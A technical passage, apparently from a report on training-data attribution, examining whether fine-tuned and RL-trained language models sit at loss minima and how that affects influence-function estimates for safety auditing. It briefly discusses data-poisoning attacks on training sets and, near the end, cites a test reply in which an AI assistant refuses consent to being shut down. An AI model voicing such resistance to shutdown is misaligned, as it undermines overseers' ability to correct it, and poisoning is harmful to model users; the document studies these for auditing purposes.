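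Kalra and colleagues measured how far OLMo-2 7B could move along a fine-tuning step before its pretraining loss rose. When the fine-tuning data were mostly mathematics, this distance was about a tenth of the distance at which loss on the other tasks rose. Mixing in pretraining text increased it, and a mix with about 70% pretraining text allowed the largest step before loss rose on any task. A model trained on such a mix could minimise only the combined loss, at a point where the slopes of the losses on the two parts cancel.

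This measurement is also evidence that pretraining did not end at an exact minimum. At an exact minimum, no small step lowers the loss, so the safe distance would be zero. The measured distance was greater than zero, so the pretraining loss still sloped downwards along the fine-tuning step, at least on the batches tested.

### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper way to fine-tune. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, describe the standard form, which amounts to replacing a frozen matrix W₀ with

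W = W₀ + γBA

If W₀ is an m × n matrix, B is m × r and A is r × n, where the rank r is much smaller than m and n. The constant γ scales BA. After training, developers can add γBA to W₀ and release a model that looks ordinary.

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix W. By the chain rule, the gradient is γGAᵀ for the adapter matrix B and γBᵀG for the adapter matrix A. Both can be zero when G is not. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 16, setting both to zero still leaves G free in about 99% of its dimensions. A finished LoRA run can therefore be at a stationary point for the adapter while the loss still has a large gradient with respect to the frozen weights.

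The two-weight example behaves the same way if fine-tuning can change only b. Given enough steps, b reaches 2, and the slope of the fine-tuning loss with respect to b is zero. But a is still 0, and the slope with respect to a is −10.

Even within the adapter, many settings of A and B share the same minimum because they give the same W. Replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves W unchanged for any invertible r × r matrix M; doubling B and halving A is one example. At rank 16, this gives 256 directions with zero curvature at any stationary point, so the adapter's Hessian can't be inverted without damping.

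Lee and colleagues found that some versions of LoRA have a much larger maximum curvature than standard LoRA, which explains why they need lower learning rates. These versions start from the same pretrained network but differ in the initial values of the adapter matrices A and B. An adapter's curvature can therefore depend on the values chosen for A and B as well as on what the network computes.

### Reinforcement learning

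In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring rule assigns them rewards, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) studied a common method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

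In reinforcement learning, a recent copy of the model writes the answers used for training, so the training data change as the model does. The expected reward over a fixed set of prompts is still a function of the weights and can have a maximum. But to estimate the slope of the expected reward at the released weights, an auditor needs new answers from the released model, because answers saved earlier in training came from different weights.

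A zero gradient is weak evidence of an optimum here. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the scores are zero and the prompt contributes no reward gradient. Kim and colleagues' main experiments use groups of six answers. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all six answers will be wrong 94% of the time, so the problem usually contributes no reward gradient even though the model almost always fails at it.

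Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, as *Integrating Performance Tools in Model Reasoning for GPU Kernel Optimization* (2025) describes. This penalty can change whether an optimum exists. The earlier one-weight model gives the right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). If each right answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is p, which again has no maximum. If the model starts at p = 0.5, the penalty can be half the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which measures how much the output probabilities have changed. The expected reward minus this penalty is highest at w = 2, where p = 0.88 and the expected reward alone still has a slope of 0.105.

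Kim and colleagues leave the penalty out, citing evidence that it hinders exploration, so an auditor cannot assume that a run had one.

### Averaged and merged models

Averaging several checkpoints gives weights that no training run ended on. When the checkpoints come from one run, averaging mostly removes noise. If random batches make the weight a jump between +0.01 and −0.01, its average is close to zero. But the weight b is still moving toward the minimum, so its average lags behind. Over the last 500 of the 1,000 steps, b averages 0.928, which is further from the minimum than its final value of 0.905.

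Averaging separate runs is riskier. The loss (w² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1, but their average, 0, is a local maximum. The gradient is also zero there, so a test that checks only the gradient would not distinguish it from a minimum.

Developers also merge models fine-tuned for different tasks. If both losses are quadratic with the same curvature matrix, the average of their minima is the minimum of the combined loss, but with different curvatures it generally isn't. No one seems to have published measurements of how close merged language models come to a stationary point of any loss.

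### Early stopping as a weight penalty

A model trained for too long on a small data set can fit the quirks of that data and get worse on new data. Developers therefore often use early stopping, which means they stop training when the loss on separate validation data no longer improves, although the training loss is still falling.

For a quadratic loss, stopping early has nearly the same effect as penalising movement away from the starting weights. Take one direction with curvature h and its minimum at w*. Each step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so after k steps from w₀

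w − w* = (1 − ηh)ᵏ (w₀ − w*)

Now suppose that training runs to the end on the loss plus a penalty of ½μ(w − w₀)². The slope of the total is zero when h(w − w*) + μ(w − w₀) = 0, which gives

w − w* = [μ/(h + μ)] (w₀ − w*)

The two results match if μ/(h + μ) = (1 − ηh)ᵏ. When ηhk is small, the right side is about 1 − ηhk and the left side is about 1 − h/μ, so

μ ≈ 1/(ηk)

The strength of the implied penalty is 1/(ηk), where η is the step size and k is the number of steps, so longer training weakens it. If the step size varies, the sum of the step sizes replaces ηk.

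*Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) relates early stopping to ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Weight decay is the same as penalising distance from the starting weights only if training starts at zero. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so stopping it early is like penalising distance from those weights.

In the two-weight example, ηk is 10 after 1,000 steps, so μ is about 0.1. The penalty predicts b well at first, then less well:

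| Steps | b after stopping early | b with penalty 1/(ηk) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| 10,000 | 0.368 | 0.500 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0.091 |

At 1,000 steps, a penalty of 0.0951 gives exactly the stopped value of b. The slope of the training loss there, +0.00905, cancels the slope of the penalty, −0.00905. The stopped weight is therefore at a minimum of the training loss plus the penalty, though the developer never specified that combined loss. The penalty adds 0.0951 to the curvature along b, as damping would.

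### Where the resemblance ends

No single penalty matches every direction, because the matching penalty is zero for the steep weight a, which reached its minimum exactly, and 0.0951 for b. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) proves that early stopping is exactly equivalent to a generalised penalty for linear models with squared error. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) finds that early stopping and an ordinary weight penalty generally differ unless one adjusts the strength for each parameter. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) reports that the two perform similarly in linear networks, but models can perform equally well with different weights.

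The derivation also assumes fixed curvature, which a neural network doesn't have. The two paths still partly resemble each other for other convex losses. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) connects them even when no finite weights minimize the training loss. A language model's loss is not convex in its weights, so these results don't cover language models.

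Choosing when to stop training causes another difference. Suppose the validation loss has the same curvatures as the training loss but has its minimum at (0.01, 0.905). After the first step a is 0, and the validation loss falls until b passes 0.905, so training stops there. At that point the validation loss has a slope of −1 in a and the training loss has a slope of 0.00905 in b, so neither loss is stationary, even though early stopping has found the best point on the path. The derivation also holds k fixed, but removing a training example could change when the validation loss stops improving.

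### Learning rates and catastrophic overtraining

Two runs that reach the same fine-tuning loss can still end in different places. The clearest evidence comes from research on why longer pretraining sometimes makes a model worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this effect catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B that had trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The 3-trillion-token version was better before fine-tuning but scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test afterwards. They did not see the effect in models with seven billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

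In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about one billion weights (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) at several constant learning rates. They checked the validation loss every 500 steps and stopped training after three checks without improvement, or after 30,000 steps. They also tested the models' general abilities on six benchmarks.

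All the fine-tuned models lost some general ability. Among models with the same training loss, those trained with higher learning rates had lost more, and their internal representations had changed more. The fine-tuning loss therefore doesn't determine the final weights. A tool that refers to "the minimum" of that loss assumes a unique point, but these runs ended at different points.

Rofin and colleagues then asked why later pretraining checkpoints forget more. They estimated sharpness by adding small random noise to the weights and measuring the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. On a model with 14 million weights, this estimate closely followed the largest curvature of the loss. Across five larger models, sharpness rose as the pretraining learning rate fell. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, it stayed flat while the rate was constant and then rose steeply. SmolLM3-3B checkpoints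 also began to forget more after fine-tuning once the pretraining learning rate started to fall.

The two-weight example suggests how sharpness could cause forgetting. Fine-tuning moved a by 0.1, which added 0.5 to the pretraining loss. If the curvature of a had been 200, the same move would have added 1.0.

It is less certain that the falling learning rate causes the sharpness. Rofin and colleagues continued pretraining SmolLM3-3B for 2,000 steps, once with the learning rate lowered halfway through and once without. Sharpness was similar in both runs and fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that a change of training text disturbed it, and do not claim to have shown causation. Springer and colleagues pretrained small models for different lengths of time, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. Sensitivity to noise still grew with the number of tokens, so the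 final learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, although the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates.

This sharpness estimate cannot show whether a model is at a minimum, because the KL divergence is zero without noise and never negative, whatever the model's training loss. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) approximates the divergence as ½ε²vᵀFv for a small step of length ε in direction v, where F is the Fisher matrix. For next-token prediction with cross-entropy, F equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. The estimate therefore misses both negative curvature and any remaining gradient.

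### Gradients and curvature after the later stages

Few studies measure the gradient after fine-tuning. In *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, Nair and Tao (2026) logged the gradient norm while training small models on 10,000 mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the norm fluctuated between 1.7 and 2.5 with full fine-tuning and settled around 0.2 to 0.3 with LoRA and a variant of it. For OLMo-1B with LoRA, it levelled off at about 0.5 as the learning rate fell, a pattern they describe as classic convergence.

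A falling learning rate stops the weights whatever the slope of the loss, so a gradient norm that levels off at 0.5 does not show that they reached a stationary point. The lower LoRA norms do not show that those runs came closer to a stationary point either, because they exclude the frozen weights and depend on how the adapter's scale is split between A and B.

The curvature measurements are also incomplete:

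- **Fine-tuning without gradients.** *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) tracked two pretrained models during fine-tuning that estimated slopes from loss values alone. The largest curvature did not settle at the edge of stability, possibly because the models started in flat regions. The runs with one model, RoBERTa, were too volatile to show a clear trend.
- **Fine-tuning on mathematics.** *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) plots curvatures for a fine-tuned Llama 2-7B. It varies only 128 numbers per weight matrix, ignores interactions between blocks of weights, and plots magnitudes, so negative curvatures would look positive.
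- **Fine-tuning on code.** Granziol and Juarev tested whether curvature could be calculated separately for each layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model. The approximation was poor, with errors about as large as the quantity itself. They did not report the model's lowest curvature.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Kim and colleagues added random noise to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training and measured the average rise in the GRPO loss on a fixed batch of 32 prompts. It was 0.44 after ordinary GRPO and 0.06 after a version designed to find flatter regions.

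The reinforcement learning result shows that the loss curves upwards on average. It gives no information about the gradient, because the noise is as likely to go uphill as downhill, so the two effects cancel. Some curvatures could still be negative if positive ones outweigh them. *Steepest Paths First* measured the Fisher matrix in more detail, but before reinforcement learning began.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, report that pretraining creates a basin for basic abilities and that later fine-tuning creates others for abilities such as mathematics and safety. A basin here is a region where random changes to the weights hardly affect performance. It need not contain a minimum, and they found that changing the weights in the worst directions still sharply reduced performance.

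Cai and colleagues averaged over many batches to measure the lowest curvature for pretraining, but no one seems to have published a similar measurement for models after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. No one appears to have reported the full gradient over the fine-tuning data for large models either.

### Three ways to miss the optimum

A tool can find a nonzero gradient for three different reasons. The run may have stopped early, the tool may be using the wrong loss, or training may have changed the weights only within a subspace. The fine-tuned two-weight example can show each problem separately:

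| Problem | Weights trained | Final (a, b) | Loss used by the tool | Slopes | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | Both, for 100 steps | (0.1, 0.916) | Fine-tuning | (0, −0.011) | (0, 1.084) |
| Wrong loss | Both, to the end | (0.1, 2) | Pretraining | (10, 0.02) | (−0.1, −2) |
| Subspace only | b, to the end | (0, 2) | Fine-tuning | (−10, 0) | (0.1, 0) |

If the run stopped early, the Newton step completes the training. If the step uses the wrong loss, it undoes the fine-tuning and returns the model to the pretraining minimum. If training was restricted to a subspace, the step changes a weight that the developer had frozen.

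Each case needs a different remedy. More training helps only if the run stopped early. If the tool uses the wrong loss, the auditor needs a correct account of the last training stage, including its data and penalties. For LoRA, an auditor can calculate slopes and curvatures over the adapter weights alone. The tool then estimates how the adapter would have changed with the pretrained weights held fixed. That estimate is useful for studying the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data.

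Pooling the data from all stages does not solve the problem. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that an influence function calculated on pooled data assumes the final weights are optimal for both stages, although later training may have made the model worse on the earlier data. In the fully fine-tuned example, the slope of the pooled loss with respect to *a* is still 10, all of it from pretraining.

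## Influence functions and what they estimate away from a minimum

An auditor who finds that a model gives dangerous advice may want to know which training examples led to it. The direct test is to delete an example, retrain the model and see whether the advice changes, but repeating this for millions of examples is impractical. Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation on the trained model.

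Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s for small linear models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning. In one demonstration, they trained a linear classifier to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They had removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, and three of the four who remained had returned. The classifier then made many mistakes on children. It was hard to see why from its learned weights, because 14 of the 127 patient features had larger weights than the one marking a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated influences on one mistaken prediction, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

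### Deriving the formula

Let ℓ(w) be the loss on the training example in question, N the number of training examples, and q(w) the quantity the auditor wants to explain, such as the loss on a particular answer. The derivation tracks how the minimum of the training loss moves as the training example's weight falls by a fraction ε.

1. The weights w(ε) minimise L(w) − εℓ(w). At ε = 1/N, the example is gone.
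2. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇L(w(ε)) − ε∇ℓ(w(ε)) = 0. At ε = 0 this reduces to g = 0, where g is the gradient of the training loss at the trained weights. **A non-zero gradient breaks the derivation at this line.**
3. If line 2 holds at ε = 0 and the Hessian H is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees a smooth path of solutions. Differentiating line 2 along the path gives (H − ε∇²ℓ) dw/dε − ∇ℓ = 0.
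4. Setting ε = 0 gives dw/dε = H⁻¹∇ℓ.
5. Removing the example therefore changes the weights by about (1/N) H⁻¹∇ℓ.
6. By the chain rule, q changes by about (1/N) ∇qᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ.

Line 6 is the influence estimate. An auditor can calculate H⁻¹∇q once for each behaviour and then multiply it by the gradient of every training example, which takes far less compute than retraining.

Lines 4 to 6 still give numbers if training stopped early. To see what is missing, take one Newton step from the stopped weights on the loss without the example. To first order in ε, the step is

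δ + εH⁻¹(∇ℓ + ∇²ℓ δ)

where δ = −H⁻¹g is the Newton step on the full training loss. It represents the training that the run never finished. Since δ is the same for every example, it does not affect their ranking. Koh and Liang use this argument to defend the formula near a minimum. They drop the ∇²ℓ δ term because it is proportional to both ε and g, which leaves δ plus the influence estimate.

A small training gradient g at the stopped weights does not guarantee that the dropped term is small, because the step δ from there to the minimum can be long in directions where the loss is flat. The term differs between examples, so leaving it out can change their ranking. Adding it to an example's gradient at the stopped weights approximates that example's gradient at the minimum.

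### The formula on the stopped run

Suppose the two-weight loss is an average over 100 training examples. Each example's loss has the same curvatures as the average but its own lowest point, and these lowest points average to zero. The average differs from the original loss only by a constant, which does not affect any slope. One example's loss is lowest at a = 0, b = 2.

At the true minimum, where b = 0, the slope of this example's loss along b is 0.01 × (0 − 2) = −0.02. Dividing by the curvature, 0.01, and by N = 100 gives a predicted change in b of −0.0200 if the example is removed. The loss on the other 99 examples has its minimum at b = −0.0202, so the estimate is off by 1%.

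At the stopped weights, where b = 0.905, the same formula gives −0.0110. The table compares this value with the results of several kinds of retraining, and adds a second example whose loss is lowest at a = 0, b = 0.5. In every retraining run, each remaining example keeps its weight of 1/100 in the loss.

| Change in b | Without the example at b = 2 | Without the example at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
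| Difference between the minima with and without the example | −0.0202 | −0.0051 |
| Difference after 1,000 steps from the start, with and without it | −0.0010 | +0.0004 |
| Training on from the stopped weights to the new minimum | −0.925 | −0.910 |
| Influence formula at the stopped weights | −0.0110 | +0.0040 |
| Influence formula with damping of 0.0951 | −0.0010 | +0.0004 |

For the example at 0.5, the formula evaluated at the stopped weights gives the wrong sign for how the minimum would move. Throughout the 1,000 steps, b was above 0.5, so this example pulled it down. At the minimum, b is below 0.5, so the example pulls it up. The formula's sign is correct for the example's effect on the actual run.

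It still overestimates the effect of removal on that run by a factor of about ten, because it assumes that training lasts long enough for b to adjust fully. Damping of 0.0951, the penalty strength that exactly reproduced the early-stopped value of b, corrects this almost completely. Most of the change in the third row comes from the extra training and depends little on which example is missing.

### An early success and a later failure

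Koh and Liang tested the formula on a small convolutional network that had not converged. It had 2,616 weights and was trained on a tenth of MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Training it for another 500,000 steps after the first 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian had directions of negative curvature, so they added damping of 0.01.

For each of the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on a test image, the model was trained for 30,000 more steps from its existing weights with that image left out. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation and 0 none.

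This result is encouraging, but it shows less than it appears to. The retraining started from the trained weights, so it doesn't show what a new run would have produced. The test also covered only the images with the largest predicted effects. And correlation ignores any constant shift, so if extra training had the same effect for every image, it would not lower the correlation.

According to Bae and colleagues, however, Basu, Pope and Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) that the estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining. Accuracy depended on the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay, the method for inverting the Hessian, and the test example. Basu and colleagues used strong weight penalties or trained to convergence, which should have made the estimates match retraining more closely.

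### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues asked why the estimates disagree with retraining. They built a chain of calculations that leads from retraining to the influence estimate and changes one thing at a time:

| Calculation | What it minimises | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | L − εℓ | |
| Retraining from the trained weights | L − εℓ | Warm-start gap |
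| The same with damping | L − εℓ + a penalty on distance from the trained weights | Proximity gap |
| Proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) | The same, with L replaced by a loss that the trained weights already minimise | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearised PBRF | A quadratic approximation of the PBRF's loss | Linearisation error |
| Influence estimate | The same approximation, solved inexactly | Solver error |

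The warm-start gap exists because a network's loss has many minima, and the starting weights affect which one training reaches. If the weight b had zero curvature, for example, gradient descent would leave it wherever it started. The proximity gap comes from damping, which holds the weights near their trained values. The non-convergence gap is the effect of the further training the original run needed to converge.

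Bae and colleagues call these three "gaps" because they are differences between questions someone might reasonably ask. The remaining two, linearisation error and solver error, are errors in answering the final question. Linearisation error comes from treating the removal of a whole example as an infinitesimal change. Solver error arises because nobody can exactly invert the curvature matrix of a large network.

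For each model, they deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and ran the whole chain for each deletion. They measured each difference as the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data:

| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
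| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Logistic regression is a linear classifier with a single minimum, and it was trained to convergence, so all five differences vanish. In the multilayer perceptron (a plain network of fully connected layers) and ResNet-20 (a deeper convolutional network), the three gaps account for nearly all the disagreement.

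On the transformer, a small language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest part. Bae and colleagues had trained the model for only ten epochs because it soon began to overfit. The non-convergence gap was only slightly larger than the warm-start gap, at 61.7 against 57.9, with an uncertainty of about 5 on the second figure. Linearisation and solver errors were also larger relative to the gaps than in the image networks. The sizes could change if the same steps came in a different order, so they are a rough guide to which problem matters most.

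In further tests on the perceptron, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five differences. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Deleting more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error.

### The question that the formula answers

The PBRF is the point in the chain where the trained weights become optimal, even if training stopped early. Write wₛ for the trained weights and yᵢ(w) for the network's output on training example i. The PBRF is the w that minimises

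(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(yᵢ(w), yᵢ(wₛ)) − εℓ(w) + (λ/2)‖w − wₛ‖²

Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at a new output lies above the tangent drawn at the present one:

Dᵢ(y, yₛ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yₛ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)

For squared error, this is half the squared distance between the new and old outputs. For cross-entropy, it is the KL divergence from the old predicted probabilities to the new ones. In both cases, the model's current prediction replaces the correct label as the target.

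The trained weights wₛ are optimal by construction when ε = 0, because only the divergences and the distance penalty remain. The divergences cannot be negative, since a convex loss never falls below its tangent, and the penalty cannot be negative either. All of them are zero at w = wₛ, so no other weights can do better, no matter how early training stopped.

The condition that failed in line 2 of the derivation therefore holds for this new loss, and the remaining steps are valid. *Understanding AI from the Inside* shows that the derivative of the PBRF at ε = 0 is exactly (G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix and I is the identity matrix. At the trained weights, the derivative of each divergence with respect to every output is zero, so G is the exact Hessian of the divergence term.

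The PBRF describes how the weights would change if further training raised the loss on one example while keeping the model's other predictions and its weights close to their present values. On the stopped two-weight run without damping, it changes b by −0.0111 for the example at 2 and by +0.0041 for the example at 0.5. The influence formula gave −0.0110 and +0.0040.

Bae and colleagues found similarly close agreement in most real networks. The table gives the correlation between the influence estimate of a change in test loss and the change under each kind of retraining, for networks trained on MNIST:

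| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The safest reading of the first two columns is that the influence estimates had no dependable relation to retraining, despite the correlation of −0.55. A few extreme deletions probably produced that value, since the rank correlation for the same test, which is less sensitive to outliers, was 0.01. What appears to be the same comparison elsewhere in the paper has a correlation of −0.10. With only 20 deletions, correlations between about −0.44 and 0.44 are hard to distinguish from zero.

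For the comparison with retraining from scratch, Bae and colleagues trained the new networks for 50% more epochs than the original model, so the measured changes include the effect of longer training. A developer who wanted to know how an example had affected the model would more likely retrain for the original number of epochs.

To remove the effect of extra training, they also continued training from the existing weights twice, once with the full data and once without the example, and took the difference. On four data sets, this difference had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.92 with influence estimates, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary retraining from the trained weights. Both runs in each pair are real training runs on the true labels, so the result supports their explanation that much of the apparent failure came from comparing a model that had trained for longer with one that had not.

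### Predicting real retraining with a better inverse

Influence functions do badly in such tests partly because changing the initial weights or the order of the data can alter a prediction more than deleting one example does. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, therefore used a different test, the linear datamodeling score. They drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained models on each half with several random seeds. They predicted the result for each half by adding up the influence estimates of its examples. The score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the average results.

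Such tests are expensive. For GPT-2, the comparison took 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

They mainly asked how much a better calculation of the inverse curvature matrix times a vector improves accuracy. The standard iterative method starts with a guess and repeatedly corrects it, much as gradient descent does, so it has the same difficulty with flat directions. Stopping after J corrections of size α has nearly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping, just as stopping training early has nearly the same effect as a weight penalty. Non-convergence in both the model and the solver can therefore degrade an influence estimate.

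A popular shortcut, EKFAC, avoids the iterations by simplifying the matrix. It ignores interactions between layers and treats the inputs to each layer as independent of the gradients that flow back to it. These simplifications make the inverse quick to calculate but biased, and more computing time can't remove the bias.

Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, combines the two. It starts from the EKFAC answer and applies the iterative corrections, multiplying each by the EKFAC inverse so that flat and steep directions improve at similar rates. Suppose EKFAC estimated the curvature of b as 0.02 instead of 0.01. Its answer along b would be half the correct one, but each full-sized correction would halve the remaining error, leaving it at about 0.05% of the correct answer after ten. In practice, ASTRA usually converged within 200 iterations, while the standard method can take thousands.

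Influence functions calculated with ASTRA scored around 0.5 in many settings. Averaging estimates from models trained with different seeds often raised this to 0.6. The gain over EKFAC was largest for ResNet-9, a convolutional network, where EKFAC requires additional simplifications. ASTRA with averaging scored 0.6 there, compared with 0.25 for EKFAC, though some of that difference may come from the averaging.

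This result is consistent with the tiny solver errors that Bae and colleagues found. They ran the slow iterative method for 5,000 to 10,000 steps per estimate and repeated it five times, so their inverse was already accurate. Wang and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by using the shortcut instead.

When they also restricted the estimates to high-curvature directions on MNIST and a similar data set of clothing images, the scores fell markedly. The flat directions therefore hold much of the information needed to estimate influence, and damping affects those directions most. Wang and colleagues set the damping from the learning rate and the number of training steps, using the 1/(ηk) rule from SOURCE, a method that follows the training run. In the two-weight example, almost the same amount of damping made the estimates agree with a repeated 1,000-step run.

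Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a more exact inverse may bring little benefit until other problems, such as randomness in training, are solved. On the clothing images, ASTRA's advantage grew much larger once they averaged over seeds, which suggests that this randomness had been the main obstacle. Even a score of 0.6 is a moderate correlation, well below the agreement with the PBRF.

### Which uses can accept that question

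Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually have in mind. Their evidence supports this for the small networks they tested. Whether this makes the method useful for safety work depends on how the auditor plans to use the estimates.

The PBRF is well suited to finding mislabelled data because an example with a wrong label usually conflicts with the model's other predictions, and the PBRF measures how much the model would change if it were trained to increase its loss on that example. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of MNIST images, then ranked every image by its PBRF influence on its own loss. The top 20% contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence functions gave similar results.

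However, their only baseline was checking images at random. Checking the examples with the highest training loss takes much less computation than using influence functions. Koh and Liang did compare these two methods on spam emails with flipped labels, and influence functions did better, but they used a linear classifier, for which the assumptions hold.

An auditor investigating an unwanted behaviour can also reasonably use influence scores to shortlist training documents, then read the highest-ranked ones for a plausible cause. Mistakes in the ranking waste time but do little other harm, provided nobody treats a document's absence from the list as proof that it had no effect. A document that the model now fits almost perfectly has a gradient near zero, and so an influence score near zero, even if it strongly shaped the model early in training.

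A developer who wants to filter a training set so that the next model lacks a dangerous ability needs to know the effect of actual retraining. The next model will start from new random weights, and nothing will hold its predictions close to those of the old one. The PBRF leaves out both facts. Relying on it is risky because even the direction of an effect can depend on how long the next run lasts. Removing the example at b = 0.5 raises b in a short run and lowers it in a complete one.

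The scores on random halves of the data are somewhat reassuring because they come from real retraining. But a random half contains much the same mixture of topics as the whole. A safety filter removes nearly everything on one topic, which is a larger and more concentrated change, so adding up the effects of single examples may not predict the result. Koh and Liang left the influence of whole subpopulations as an open question.

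Testing claims about responsibility also requires retraining. A claim in an incident report that a model would not have caused some harm without a particular source of data is a claim about a model trained without that source. Similarly, a claim that a developer has removed a person's data from a model implies a comparison with a model trained without that data.

Bae and colleagues include data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training examples, among the uses for which the PBRF can replace retraining. This is harder to accept when the model has yet to be trained, because the attack works only if the victim's actual training run produces the intended behaviour. Koh and Liang checked their own attack by retraining, and they flipped the prediction on 335 of 591 test images by making imperceptible changes to one training image. But they trained only the top layer of the network,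 which amounts to fitting a linear classifier, so their result provides little evidence about networks trained in full.

In these cases, influence estimates can still help choose which data to test. Testing requires retraining with and without that data, on a smaller model if necessary, and with enough random seeds to separate the effect from noise.

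## Tests of influence functions on language models

Most of the evidence on influence functions comes from networks small enough to retrain many times. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to language models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reported that influence functions usually did worse than a much simpler method on models with seven billion weights, and gave non-convergence as one of three reasons.

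### Scaling the calculation to 52 billion weights

Grosse and colleagues inverted the curvature with EKFAC, the shortcut that ignores interactions between layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Gauss-Newton matrix has 10¹² entries. EKFAC approximates this matrix from two matrices of a million entries each, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Inverting these two small matrices is enough to invert the whole approximation. EKFAC also remeasures the curvature along each of the million directions that the small matrices define, which corrects part of the error.

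They included only the fully connected layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights, and set the damping to a tenth of each layer's average curvature. This damping is much larger than the curvature in flat directions. In the two-weight example, it would be 5.0, which is 500 times the curvature of b.

Computing a gradient for every training document would have taken as much computation as pretraining. "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" therefore compressed the gradients of many test questions, held them in memory together, and compared them all with each training gradient as it was computed. It searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens this way, a fraction of the training text.

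Grosse and colleagues checked the estimates against the PBRF, the response that holds the model's other predictions and weights near their current values. They did this on small networks and on a language model with 810 million weights, where they could only approximate the PBRF by running many training steps. EKFAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA, the slow iterative method, and better than a plain comparison of gradients. Grosse and colleagues did not compare any estimate with retraining, and they left open how well the PBRF captures the effects of training that matter.

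### Reading the highest-ranked passages

One test question used a reply in which an AI assistant said it did not consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. For the 810-million-weight model, the top passages only had words in common with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". Grosse and colleagues saw this shift from shared words to shared themes across many questions as models grew.

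They also found that influence was spread widely. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. For the eight questions whose distributions they plotted, the estimates implied that adding another copy of any one passage would multiply the probability of the answer by at most about 2.7. A passage had almost no influence if its key phrases came in the opposite order to those in the question and answer.

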